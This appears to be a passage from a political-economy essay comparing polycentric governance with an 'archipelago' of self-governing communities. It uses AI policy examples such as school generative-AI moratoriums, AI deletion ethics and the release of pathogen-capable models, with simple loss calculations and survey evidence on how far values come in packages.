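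For example, two towns of equal size might have to decide how freely schoolchildren may use generative AI, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Everyone in the first town wants 2, and everyone in the second wants 8. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the rule they live under and the rule they want, so a rule twice as far off is four times as bad.

The single rule that does the least total harm is 5, halfway between the two. It is 3 points from what each person wants, so it does each person 3² = 9 units of harm. If each town chooses for itself, nobody is harmed by their own town's rule. But pupils from both towns compete for the same university places. The strict town's pupils compete against essays that AI has polished, while universities discount the marks of the permissive town's pupils. Suppose this spillover does each person *e* units of harm, and a common rule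 would remove it. Then the single rule does less harm than local choice only if *e* is greater than 9.

The figure of 9 depends on how far apart the towns are. If they wanted 4 and 6, each person would lose only 1 under a single rule at 5, and a much smaller spillover would justify that rule. In general, each person's loss under a single rule at the midpoint is a quarter of the square of the gap. Deep disagreement is therefore a reason to decide separately, provided the spillover does not grow with it.

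Some arrangements fall between full local choice and a single rule. As von Hagen notes, a central body can set a minimum standard and let local governments go further. If settings caused trouble for the neighbours only below 4 or above 6, the central body could permit anything from 4 to 6, and each town would move to the nearer end of that range.

| Arrangement | First town's rule | Second town's rule | Loss to each person |
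|---|---|---|---|
| Each town chooses freely | 2 | 8 | *e* |
| One rule for both | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Any rule from 4 to 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The permitted range always beats the single rule in this case, and it beats free choice once *e* is greater than 4. A polycentric order can routinely have a wider body set the limits and a narrower one choose within them. So can an archipelago, but each limit takes part of a decision away from the islands.

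The theorem assumes that a central body will impose the same rule everywhere. If it could set 2 in one town and 8 in the other while also controlling the spillover, there would be no need for local choice. Von Hagen observes that central governments do sometimes vary what they provide. Before 1989, West Germany's federal government supplied more intense military defence in the east, where people felt the Soviet threat more keenly. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons to doubt that central governments will vary provision well. Central officials rarely know what people in each place want, and they face strong political pressure to treat everyone equally. That pressure is probably stronger on value questions than on roads or parks. A parliament that has called a practice a violation of children's rights can hardly permit it in the next town.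 Oates offers his conclusions as rough guidelines, not absolute rules.

A more serious problem for any territorial scheme is that people who agree do not always live together. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews mixed evidence on whether people sort themselves into like-minded communities. Communities with less pollution attract newcomers, but Rhode and Strumpf found that communities had become more alike over time, the opposite of what sorting should produce. If half of each town wants 2 and the other half 8, and each town settles on 5, then everyone loses 9 even with full local choice. In that case, the gains that Oates described are available only to groups that people join for their views rather than their address.

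Economists also propose using payments to deal with spillovers. A central government can give a town a matching grant, which covers a share of its spending on something that also benefits its neighbours, so that the town provides more of it. Agrawal and colleagues also review models in which communities solve the problem by making voluntary payments to one another, though they treat these as exceptions. Payments work better for goods such as parks than for matters of principle, because a community that regards a practice as a religious duty may take an offer of money to give it up as an insult. The size of a grant should also depend on the size of the spillover, which local governments can misstate. Von Hagen cites research by Robert Inman that found only a very weak link between spillovers and the federal grants that American states and cities receive.

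### Spillovers with no physical effect

Moral spillovers are harder to fit into this comparison. Suppose one town believes some AI systems are conscious and that deleting them is a kind of killing, while a neighbouring town deletes old systems whenever it replaces them. The first town gets no smoke from this, and no one there would notice if the deletions stopped. Yet the deletions may distress its residents more than any smog would. If *e* measures how much worse off people think they are, a moral spillover can easily push it past 9, and Oates's comparison would then favour a single rule for both towns.

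But the comparison assumes that a common rule removes the spillover, and with moral objections this is often false. Return to the school example and suppose that people care about the other town's rule as well as their own. Give the other town's rule a weight of *m*, so that each person's loss is

(own town's rule − ideal)² + *m* × (other town's rule − ideal)²

Under local choice, each person's own rule is perfect, and the other town's is 6 points away, so the loss is 36*m*. With a single rule of 5, the loss is 9 + 9*m*, because each person lives under a compromise and watches the other town live under it too. The single rule is better only if *m* is greater than one third, meaning that people care more than a third as much about how others live as about how they live themselves. The spillover from the other town's choice would then have to cause each person a loss of more than 12, not just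 more than the 9 they lose by living under the compromise. For deletion there may be no compromise. The common authority can allow it or forbid it, and either way one town loses everything it wanted.

Offence is also hard to measure. Instruments can detect smog, but only the offended person can report how strong the offence is. People who expect the size of *e* to determine who decides have a reason to exaggerate their offence, and much more room to do so than a town applying for a grant.

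The archipelago's defenders have a more basic objection, that counting moral spillovers would abolish local choice. Communities need separate rules because their members disapprove of how the others live. If disapproval were enough to move a question to a higher authority, every question worth deciding locally would move. The rule would also reward intolerance, since the group least able to bear its neighbours' habits would gain the most power over them. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's feeling for their own opinion and another person's offence at it are no more equal than an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it. Nozick follows the same reasoning in giving moral spillovers no weight.

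This reply is convincing when the objection is only offence. Someone who dislikes the thought of strangers talking to a devout assistant, or an irreverent one, has no good claim to a say in it. But the strongest moral objections are usually made on behalf of someone else. In the nineteenth century, people in Massachusetts who opposed slavery in Georgia were not physically affected by it. They objected because of what it did to the enslaved, who could not vote or leave. People who object to deletion similarly say that it harms the AI system. If they are right, deletion directly harms a being inside the other town and is not a moral spillover. If they are wrong, their objection is only offence. So nobody can classify the objection without first deciding whether deletion harms the AI system, which is the question that divides the two towns.

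The objection to romantic chatbots for minors is similar, but easier to handle. Objectors believe the chatbot harms the child, and nearly everyone agrees that children can be harmed and cannot simply leave home. People may dispute how much harm it does, but evidence can narrow that dispute. With a possibly conscious AI system, people dispute even whether the supposed victim has moral standing. Excluding moral spillovers protects local choice, but it also amounts to ruling that the AI system does not count, while a common authority that admitted the objection would be ruling that it does.

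### Who decides whom a decision affects

Olson's principle and the 1961 criteria rest on a democratic ideal, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Ostrom and colleagues took their version from the philosopher John Dewey, who defined a "public" as everyone affected by the indirect consequences of an action so strongly that those consequences need to be controlled.

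The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Before people can vote, somebody must decide who the voters are. A vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. The all-affected principle seems to avoid this regress by giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, but whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who votes. For example, people downwind of a proposed factory are affected only if the town votes to build it, and that may be more likely if only the town votes.

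Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This avoids the circularity, but almost any body could in theory decide something that mattered to almost anyone, so the principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Polycentric governance aims to give each question to the smallest suitable body, whereas this principle would support a single body that included everyone.

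The 1961 article briefly acknowledges the problem, noting that applying its criteria "depends upon the particular institutions empowered to decide questions of scale". It adds that in the United States those institutions usually put self-determination first by letting local residents petition to form a city and then vote on it.

The choice of electorate decided the outcome in November 2002, when Los Angeles voted on whether the San Fernando Valley should leave the city. The Valley and Hollywood, which had a similar movement, together had more than 1.3 million of the city's nearly 4 million people. According to Oakerson and Svorny, 51 per cent of Valley voters supported separation, but it failed because state law also required a citywide majority. Self-determination favours counting only the votes of the Valley's residents, who wanted to govern themselves, but the all-affected principle favours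 the citywide vote, because everyone else would have to live in the smaller city that remained.

Neither group had chosen the voting rule. In the 1970s the legislature had blocked a Valley campaign by requiring the city council's approval for any separation. In the late 1990s campaigners persuaded the legislature to remove the council's veto, and in exchange accepted the requirement of two majorities. People in the harbour area also collected the necessary signatures but never got a vote, because a county commission refused after reviewing the likely effects on public finances. In practice the regress stops at whatever authority already exists, and that authority's rules can decide the outcome.

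An archipelago has this problem too, because somebody must draw the first boundaries and the common authority must judge which effects on other islands are serious enough to stop. But the problem arises less often than in a polycentric order, where it can recur with each new question. A polycentric order, however, can correct a poor assignment for one question without redrawing the boundary for all the others. For example, moving the rules on school AI from a district to a state would be easier than moving a valley out of a city.

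### Questions that affect everyone

Some questions clearly affect everyone. Matching would assign them to the whole world, which has no government to decide them. How much this matters depends on how the actions of separate groups combine. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems on this basis in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on stand for each country's efforts, those efforts can combine into a result in three simple ways.

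| Kind of problem | Result depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest-link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease |
| Best-shot | The largest effort | Deflecting an asteroid |

In an additive problem, every country's contribution helps, but each country is tempted to leave the work to others. A best-shot problem needs only one capable and willing country. If the United States can deflect an asteroid, it has good reason to do so for its own sake, and nobody else has to help. Weakest-link problems leave the least room for failure. Smallpox threatened every country as long as it circulated in one, so countries with strong health services had a reason to help those with weak ones, and they paid for part of the vaccination campaign abroad. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

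Barrett separately discusses problems of mutual restraint, where the aim is for countries not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons. Restraint often resembles a weakest-link problem, because one country's refusal can undo much of what the others achieve by holding back.

Independent centres can handle best-shot problems well, and additive ones at least partly, because a city or region that acts alone still achieves something. On weakest-link problems, independence is itself the danger, both for these centres and for the islands of an archipelago.

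### Climate action without a world government

Climate change is the best test so far of polycentric governance on a global question. Elinor Ostrom argued in *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* (2010) that people should not wait for a single global treaty. The standard theory of collective action predicts that nobody will cut emissions without a worldwide authority to enforce the cuts, since each person bears the cost but shares the benefit with billions. Ostrom replied that cutting emissions also brings local benefits. A household that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air. Small-scale action can also build trust that others are doing their part, and it lets people try and compare many approaches.

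She acknowledged several weaknesses. Industry may move from a strict region to a lax one and take its emissions along, a problem known as leakage. Regions may adopt inconsistent policies, some may certify cuts that never happened, and some will rely on others to reduce emissions.

Since then, cities, regions and companies have launched many climate initiatives, but there is little evidence that these reduced emissions, which were higher globally in 2024 than in 2010. Katharina Michaelowa and Axel Michaelowa (2017) checked 109 cross-border initiatives for basic features such as a target for cuts, a baseline and a procedure for verifying the cuts. About half had none of the features they looked for. In *Governing Climate Change* (2018), Andrew Jordan, Dave Huitema and their colleagues described growing activity at many levels but found it hard to establish how much difference it had made.

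Overlapping authority can cancel out a local effort to cut emissions. If an emissions trading scheme fixes the total that power stations may emit, a city that uses less electricity frees permits for polluters elsewhere, unless the scheme's managers also lower the total. A city's cut may also merely help its country meet a target it would have met anyway.

None of this is evidence that a central authority would have done better, because no country has been willing to create one. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and requires regular reports, which is closer to Ostrom's proposal. Many centres acting at once seem able to make slow progress on an additive problem when each of them benefits from acting. Slow progress on climate change allows more damage than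 fast progress would, but it is still worth having because each tonne of emissions avoided reduces the harm.

Ostrom's argument also assumes that people will contribute to a worldwide effort while they belong to smaller groups with claims of their own. Nancy Buchan and her colleagues tested this in *Globalization and Human Cooperation* (2009), with members of the public in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each player divided tokens among private, local and world accounts. Tokens in the local account were doubled and shared among four people from the same area, and tokens in the world account were tripled and shared among twelve people from several countries. A token was therefore worth 1 to the player in the private account, 0.5 in the local account and 0.25 in the world account, while its total value to everyone was 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

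People in more globalised countries gave more to the world account relative to the local one, and so did individuals whose lives were more connected to other countries. The researchers had also considered that contact with the wider world might instead make people retreat into their own group. The result is encouraging for nested arrangements, but it is a correlation, and people who already feel a bond with foreigners may seek out international contact. The players also shared a goal, as in the laboratory commons, so the experiment offers little guidance about people who disagree over what the world account should buy.

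### Why a model that could help make a pathogen is the hard case

Most of what makes polycentric climate action workable is missing when a developer considers releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Emissions cuts add up, so a country that does its part achieves something even if others do not. Preventing the release of a dangerous model is a weakest-link problem, because ninety careful countries get little protection if one other country lets a developer publish the model for anyone to copy. Restraint also does not bring local benefits the way insulation does. A country that holds back gives up the model's benefits, such as those in medicine, and remains exposed to everyone else's releases.

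Letting each jurisdiction decide independently adds to the risk. Suppose 50 jurisdictions each decide whether to allow an unsafe release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse: when any one member of a group can act for all, whoever most overestimates the action's merits tends to take it. Regulators read the same research and copy one another, so their mistakes are not independent and the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of jurisdictions able to approve the release.

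Overlapping authority can also protect against mistakes. If several bodies have power over the same developer and any one of them can block a release, a dangerous model gets out only if all of them wrongly allow it. This is an advantage over a self-governing community that answers only to itself, and over a single world regulator whose error would bind everyone. But the overlapping bodies would also block some releases that would have been safe, and they protect only against developers within their reach, so a developer could escape all of them by moving to a country with no such controls.

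The best argument for giving separate centres some room is that protection against an epidemic is only partly a weakest-link problem. Developing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot problem, in which one country's success can help everyone. Agrawal and colleagues observe that controlling infectious disease seems to require national and international coordination, but that local governments often have better information and political reasons to act themselves. These considerations apply to the response once a disease is spreading, and are not a reason to let each jurisdiction choose its own rule about the release.

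Almost nobody wants an epidemic, but people also disagree about how much risk to accept for better medicine or open research, and about whether people in countries with poor health services, who might suffer most, should have more say. Oates compares the harm from imposing a uniform rule with the spillover from local choice, and here both are large. A single rule imposes one attitude to risk on people who hold very different ones, while local choice could cause millions of deaths elsewhere. The spillover is the greater harm, so the question belongs to a body that covers the whole world, but no such body has the power to enforce an answer. Separate authorities have to build that power by agreement, and any country that stays out can defeat the purpose of the agreement for all the others.

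## One membership for everything, or one for each issue

Few questions about values need a worldwide body to decide them. Where smaller groups can decide, people could have either one membership for everything, as on an island, or a separate one for each question. How much people lose by having to accept all of an island's rules together depends partly on how their opinions on different questions are correlated, which surveys can measure.

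### Two ways to divide authority

In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), the political scientists Hooghe and Marks found that scholars in five fields, including European integration, federalism and American local government, favoured spreading authority over several levels but disagreed in the same way about the design.

Some favour general-purpose jurisdictions nested inside one another. A resident of Dijon belongs to one town, one department, one region and one country. Each handles many matters, and their boundaries rarely change. Others would give each task its own jurisdiction, covering whatever area the task requires, so people who share one jurisdiction may belong to different ones for other tasks. In the late 1970s, seven overlapping bodies ran or oversaw public transport around San Francisco Bay, and Donald Chisholm, who studied them, judged that the arrangement worked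 well.

| | General-purpose jurisdictions | Single-issue jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| What each one decides | Many questions | One kind of question |
| Memberships | Never overlap at the same level | Overlap freely |
| Number of levels | Few | Any number |
| Lifespan | Usually decades or more | As long as people need them |
| Main check on authority | Voice | Exit |

Single-issue jurisdictions are common. Special districts in the United States, which do jobs such as supplying water or fighting fires, increased from 12,340 in 1952 to 35,356 in 2002, and 91 per cent of them had a single function. Metropolitan Houston had 665 in 1992. But most of these districts provide things that nearly everyone wants, such as sewers, cemeteries and libraries, so their number is weak evidence that single-issue jurisdictions would suit questions on which people want opposite things.

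Hooghe and Marks look to general-purpose governments to handle conflicts over basic values, because these governments have parliaments and courts where opponents can argue and bargain. Single-issue bodies mostly avoid such conflicts by letting people choose a different body. Communities in an archipelago handle many issues together, as general-purpose governments do, but rely on people being able to leave, as single-issue bodies do. Hooghe and Marks doubt that exit works well for general-purpose governments, because leaving one usually means moving away or, where religion defines membership, changing one's identity.

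The two designs can coexist. Zürn (2020), in *Unravelling multi-level governance systems*, points out that every established Western democracy has hundreds of single-task institutions alongside its general-purpose ones, and a political centre that coordinates them. In practice, then, the choice is how many issues a single membership should cover.

### A government for each problem

The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger have taken the single-issue design furthest. They propose a Europe in which citizens could found functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions (FOCJ). Frey (2009) explains in *A New Concept of European Federalism* that the process would start in the commune, the smallest unit of local government. A European constitution would guarantee communes the freedom to form such jurisdictions, and citizens could establish one by referendum. Each jurisdiction would perform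 one task, or a few, over whatever area the task requires.

Individuals and whole communities could join such a jurisdiction. Frey compares it to a club that admits people willing to cover the cost they add. Several jurisdictions could offer the same service in the same area. Each would levy its own taxes, because Frey thinks local politicians funded by central grants treat the money as free and spend all of it. Members would elect their jurisdiction's leaders and vote in its referendums. They could often leave without moving house, and all or part of a community could leave too.

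A town under this scheme might have two school jurisdictions, with families from both living on the same street. One bans generative AI from its classrooms, and the other gives every pupil an AI tutor. Each elects its own board and taxes its own members. A family that changes its mind transfers its membership and taxes to the other jurisdiction but keeps its house, water supply and vote on the city's police.

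The example also shows some weaknesses. Adults without children would have no reason to join either jurisdiction, so both would lose the taxes that these adults now pay towards schools. The town could require everyone to join one of the two and let them choose which, but that would restore some of the compulsion that Frey wants to reduce. Rich members could leave a jurisdiction that taxed them to help poorer ones. And when a whole commune joins, the residents who voted against joining become members too.

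Frey notes that governments without territory already exist in some form. The Catholic Church governs only a tiny part of Rome, but it has rules, a foreign policy and income from members in many countries. Medieval history is less encouraging. Feudal lords in central Europe often held authority without a territorial monopoly and competed with one another. In a 2002 article, whose abstract appears in Mises Wire's *Government Without Territorial Monopoly*, Oliver Volckart concluded that this competition had consequences that undermined it. The parallel is loose, however, because feudal lords competed for labour and military security, while Frey's jurisdictions would compete under a common constitution.

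### Two school districts and student AI use

School districts in the United States are among the few single-issue jurisdictions that regularly decide contested questions of value. In early September 2026, the two largest districts restricted students' use of generative AI within hours of each other.

New York City's rule is a one-year moratorium for children up to the eighth grade, who are usually 13 or 14. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the school system's enrolment. The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high-school pupils may take part in supervised trials, and there are exceptions for some groups, including pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The Los Angeles Unified School District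 barred all its pupils from generative AI for the school year. K-12 Dive reports that pupils aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools after completing a course in responsible use.

The districts differ in how far they separate schooling from other issues. New York's school system has the same borders as the city, and the mayor controls it. Voters who dislike the moratorium can vote against the mayor, but they are then also voting on policing, housing and everything else the mayor does. Los Angeles Unified covers most of the city of Los Angeles and all or part of about two dozen smaller cities, and it has its own elected board. A voter there can oppose the board over AI and still support the mayor on housing. Chicago's voters also elect school board members separately from the mayor, and Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that candidates were signing a pledge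 to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI.

The two structures produced similar decisions. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) traces both decisions to parents' worries about technology in schools, so this case gives no reason to think a separate board responds better to parents than a mayor does.

Neither district offers the kind of exit Frey proposes, because a family's address determines its district. Parents who want AI in the classroom must find a school outside the district's control, pay for a private one or move house. A single-issue jurisdiction with a territorial monopoly therefore gives people a separate vote on that issue, but leaving it can be almost as hard as leaving an island in the archipelago.

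A district's AI policy would also have been a poor reason to move. Both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022, and Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* notes that those bans did not last. With the moratoriums, each district has changed direction twice in under four years.

The Los Angeles rule covers school-issued devices, according to States Newsroom's *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (2026). Parents decide what pupils do on their own devices at home, and a polycentric order would divide authority the same way. This division also leaves pupils free to have a chatbot write their homework essays.

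### What a package costs

Suppose a region has to settle ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether schools may use AI and whether an assistant may speak from within a faith. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so an archipelago that suited everyone perfectly would need 1,024 islands. Single-issue jurisdictions could suit everyone with 20 bodies, two for each question. If the region had a million people, the average island would have fewer than a thousand inhabitants, while the average single-issue jurisdiction would have half a million members.

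A real archipelago would have far fewer islands, and people would choose the nearest match. The simplest case has two islands with opposite answers to everything. Assume that opinion on each question splits evenly, and that a person's answer to one question gives no clue to their answers on the others. With three questions, there are eight equally common sets of opinions. Two of these match an island exactly, and the other six match the nearer island on two questions out of three. The average match is

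(2 × 3 + 6 × 2) / 8 = 2.25 questions out of 3, or 75 per cent.

The match worsens as the number of questions grows.

| Yes-or-no questions | Possible packages | Single-issue bodies needed | Average match with the nearer of two opposite islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 69% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 62% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 59% |

One government for everyone would match the average person on 50 per cent of the questions. With ten questions, choosing between two islands raises that average by only 12 percentage points. About a quarter of people (252 in every 1,024) match each island on exactly five questions, so they gain nothing from the choice.

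Defenders of the archipelago have two good replies. The first is that more islands would help. If a person could move to any of a hundred islands with random charters, the best match would agree with them on about 87 per cent of ten questions. The second is that people care about some questions much more than others. Someone who cares about one question as much as the other nine combined can choose between the two islands on that question alone. They then get what they want on that question, which carries half the weight, and on average half of what they want on the rest, for a total of 75 per cent.

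The count of 20 bodies also assumes that people who want opposite answers can live in the same place, which favours polycentric governance. They can if the question concerns schools or personal assistants, but a rule on whether high-street shops may open on a holy day applies to everyone who lives there. If separate bodies settled ten questions of this kind by majority vote, and opinion in every town split evenly, people would get their way on only half of them, compared with 62 per cent with two islands. Separate bodies could let towns set different rules, but choosing a home would still mean accepting all the local rules together, whoever makes them. Single-issue jurisdictions have their clearest advantage on questions that neighbours can answer differently, including many about software.

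### Whether values come in packages

The arithmetic changes if a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to the others well. Suppose half the population leans one way and half the other, and people follow their leaning on about four out of five questions. Two islands, one for each leaning, would then match people on about eight of ten questions. An archipelago loses little by bundling only if like-minded people already live near one another, or if opinions come in a few standard sets, each shared by enough people to fill an island.

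Nations are the closest existing thing to the archipelago's islands, since each decides most questions for its residents and most people never leave. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, studied surveys of people's values and attitudes in 76 countries. They used the fixation index, a measure from population genetics, to calculate the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group gives the same mix of answers, and 1 if a person's group perfectly predicts their answers. In the 2015 working paper, *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, 7.4 per cent of the variation lay between countries, and only 1.2 per cent between ethnic groups within a country.

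For a single yes-or-no question in two countries of equal size, an index of 7.4 per cent would mean that about 36 per cent of people in one country and 64 per cent in the other said yes. Giving each country the answer its majority wants would then suit 64 per cent of people, compared with 50 per cent under a single rule for both. For two ethnic groups of equal size, an index of 1.2 per cent would mean that roughly 45 per cent of one and 55 per cent of the other said yes. Separate islands for the two groups would then suit about 55 per cent of people, little better than the 50 per cent under one government.

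These are averages over many questions, and some values may divide countries much more sharply. People also did not choose their nation as they would choose an island, so islands could be more like-minded than countries. There is little sign of such sorting inside the United States, where people can move freely. Rhode and Strumpf found that communities there have grown more alike. *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2018) found that differences in values between American social groups were extremely small, although they have grown since the late 1990s.

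People might instead sort themselves by ideology. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) measured how far Americans' opinions on different issues go together, using a survey that put 13 policy questions to 1,137 people in January 2014 and again to 513 of them in late February. A single left–right scale predicted 14 per cent of the variation in answers. Another 42 per cent was stable between surveys, but a person's place on the scale did not predict it. The remaining 45 per cent came from answers that changed between surveys (figures are rounded).

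Ideology therefore explained 14 points out of 56, or a quarter, of the stable variation. If it explained a quarter on each of ten evenly split questions, a left-wing and a right-wing island would match people on about 70 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent if opinions were unrelated. The people surveyed had firm views on marijuana and immigration, for example, but their other opinions barely predicted them. Adding a second scale raised the variation that ideology explained from 14 points to 24, but an archipelago would probably need at least four islands to use it. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in British surveys, where people often combine opinions in ways that no ideology predicts, although ideology also plays a part.

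On the questions that Lauderdale and colleagues could compare, ideology accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in state legislators' opinions and 15 per cent of the variation in citizens' opinions. People with ideologically consistent opinions are probably the most likely to found an island community and write its charter, and they may overestimate how many others would accept all of their opinions.

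None of these surveys asked how AI systems should behave. Lauderdale and colleagues would expect opinions on lower-profile questions to be less ideologically ordered and less stable, and the manners of an AI assistant get much less public attention than abortion or taxes. Unstable opinions weaken the case for both proposals, because people gain little from getting the answer they wanted two months ago. But they are a bigger problem for an archipelago, where someone who changes their mind about one question has to move or put up with the old answer.

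### The case for bundling

These calculations treat each question as separate, but the rules that make up a way of life may depend on one another. Old Order Amish congregations in North America, for example, have rules about dress, cars, electricity and schooling that together keep members close to home and reliant on one another. Allowing cars would weaken the other rules, because members could work and make friends far away. A person who agreed with eight rules out of ten could not have 80 per cent of the Amish way of life by joining a different body for each rule.

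The Amish also show that a polycentric order can contain a group that decides many questions together, without the group living on an island of its own. Amish families use public roads, pay taxes and answer to state courts, and their church makes rules only for its own members, for people who want that. The weakness of this arrangement is that other centres must leave the group enough freedom to follow its own rules. Wisconsin fined Amish parents who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, and the case went to the US Supreme Court, which ruled for the parents in 1972. On an island of their own, the parents would not have needed anyone's permission, but their children would have had no outside court to protect them.

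Bundling also lets groups trade. Imagine a town with three groups of equal size and two proposals for its schools. The first group badly wants schools to close for its religious festival, the second badly wants AI tutors for its children, and the third wants neither. The table shows how much each group gains or loses under each outcome.

| Outcome | First group | Second group | Third group | Total |
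|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither proposal passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Festival holiday only | +10 | −2 | −2 | +6 |
| AI tutors only | −2 | +10 | −2 | +6 |
| Both | +8 | +8 | −4 | +12 |

If separate bodies vote on the two proposals, each fails by two groups to one. A single council lets the first two groups support each other's proposal, which leaves the town as a whole better off by 12. *Robert Cooter's The Strategic Constitution* (2022), a review of the legal economist's book, explains that splitting issues between separate bodies makes such bargains very difficult and loses the gains from them.

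Trading can also do harm. If each of the first two groups gained only 3 from its own proposal, instead of 10, they would still make the deal, because each would come out ahead by 1. The third group would still lose 4, so the town as a whole would be worse off by 2. The review recommends combining issues when the gains from trade are high, and separating them when the gains are low or too many citizens are unrepresented in the bargaining.

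Deals like this are also unstable unless the groups can hold one another to them. Once the first two groups have agreed to pass both proposals, the third can offer the first a better deal, keeping the holiday but dropping the tutors. The first group then gains 10 instead of 8, and the third loses 2 instead of 4. But the second and third groups would both rather have neither proposal than the holiday alone, so they can vote together to abolish it, and the town is back where it started.

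The argument from trade supports large, mixed governments better than it supports islands. Groups can trade when they care about different things, so an island that attracts people with the same priorities gives them less to trade. Like payments between towns, trades also work badly on matters of religious duty.

Another argument for bundling is that it may strengthen loyalty. Hooghe and Marks observe that people value governing themselves as a community, whether or not this gives them better services. Few people feel much loyalty to their sewer district, but a shared membership that covers most of life may make them more willing to pay for one another's schools and to accept a vote that goes against them. Zürn replies that people can feel loyal to several communities at once. In most European Union countries, more people describe themselves as both national and European than as national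 only, though most of those with both identities put their nation first.

Loyalty can also make conflict worse when group membership and values coincide. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), in *Breakdowns of social consensus*, found that ethnic diversity alone had no effect on civil conflict, and that diversity of values, if anything, made it less likely. Conflict became more likely where ethnic groups also differed in their values. A country one standard deviation higher on their measure of this overlap had a 17 per cent higher probability of conflict. An archipelago would create this overlap deliberately, because each island's members would share both a government and a set of values. If people had different memberships for different questions, their opponents on one question would more often be fellow members on another. The evidence is indirect, however, because these ethnic groups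 lived under one government and could fight over who controlled it. Groups on separate islands would have less reason to do so.

### Questions that cannot be separated

Some questions are so closely connected that deciding them separately produces a result nobody wants. For example, three families might disagree about where schools may use AI, with each wanting to keep a different part of schooling free of it.

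| | AI in lessons | AI for homework | AI for marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second family | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third family | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a different body settles each question by majority vote, AI enters all three parts of schooling, although every family wanted to keep it out of one of them. A single body could have avoided this by comparing complete plans for the school, because the answer each family wants on one question depends on the answers to the others.

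Hooghe and Marks use an idea from the economist Herbert Simon to decide which questions belong together. Simon argued that an organisation should divide its tasks so that most interactions happen inside its units and few between them. A school authority follows this principle if it sets the rules for lessons, homework and marking together and leaves water and policing to others. Scholars disagree about how often such clean divisions are possible. Chisholm, drawing on his study of transport around San Francisco Bay, thinks they usually are, but others have found that coordinating the separate bodies remains a problem.

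Single-issue bodies also tend to take on more issues. Elinor Ostrom noticed that organisations founded to manage one shared resource attracted other community problems, and Hooghe and Marks suggest that adding a task to an existing body may be more efficient than creating a new one. Communities can therefore bundle issues as they discover which ones are connected, while an island's founders have to guess at the start.

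AI makes issues harder to separate because companies are building it into ordinary software. Klein reports that this makes it very difficult for a school district to ban AI. New York's moratorium covers any program that offers pupils generative AI, so a district making a decision about AI must also decide which reading, writing and mathematics software its schools may use.

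## Keeping many authorities answerable

A body that decides one question can neglect its members as easily as a government that decides everything. Members can restrain either kind by leaving (exit) or objecting (voice), but each works better on one kind than on the other. The economist Albert Hirschman, who drew this distinction in a 1970 book, noticed that exit and voice can also work against each other, because the members who mind most about a bad decision are often the first to leave and would have argued hardest against it if they had stayed.

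### What it costs to leave

An authority can treat its members badly until leaving becomes worth the trouble. If a family would pay $40,000 to avoid giving up its home, jobs and friends, it may stay on an island even if it would pay almost that much to be free of the island's rules. A congregation that sets rules only for its members' AI assistants has much less room to mistreat members, because they can leave without moving, although leaving a close congregation can also mean losing friends.

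An archipelago's common authority can make leaving cheaper, as Alexander's free tickets would, but travel is a small part of the difficulty. A better argument for the islands is that they lose more with each departure. A family that moves away takes all its taxes with it, while someone who leaves a single-issue body takes only one fee. An island's government therefore has more reason to keep each family, though it also knows that few will leave.

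Single-issue bodies lose most of their advantage when membership depends on an address, as in the New York and Los Angeles school districts. In *Piling On* (2008), the political scientist Christopher Berry points out that overlapping school, fire and library districts do not even compete with one another for residents, because they serve the same homes.

An authority that shares its residents with others also loses less when it drives them away. Suppose ten districts each collect $500 a year from a house, and the family moves out because of one district's decisions. If nobody replaces the family, that district loses $500 and the other nine lose a combined $4,500. An island government that drove the same family out would lose the whole $5,000. Where services come with the house, each overlapping body therefore has less reason than an island would to avoid driving people away. Exit gives a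 polycentric order an advantage only on questions where neighbours can belong to different bodies.

### When one departure stops mattering

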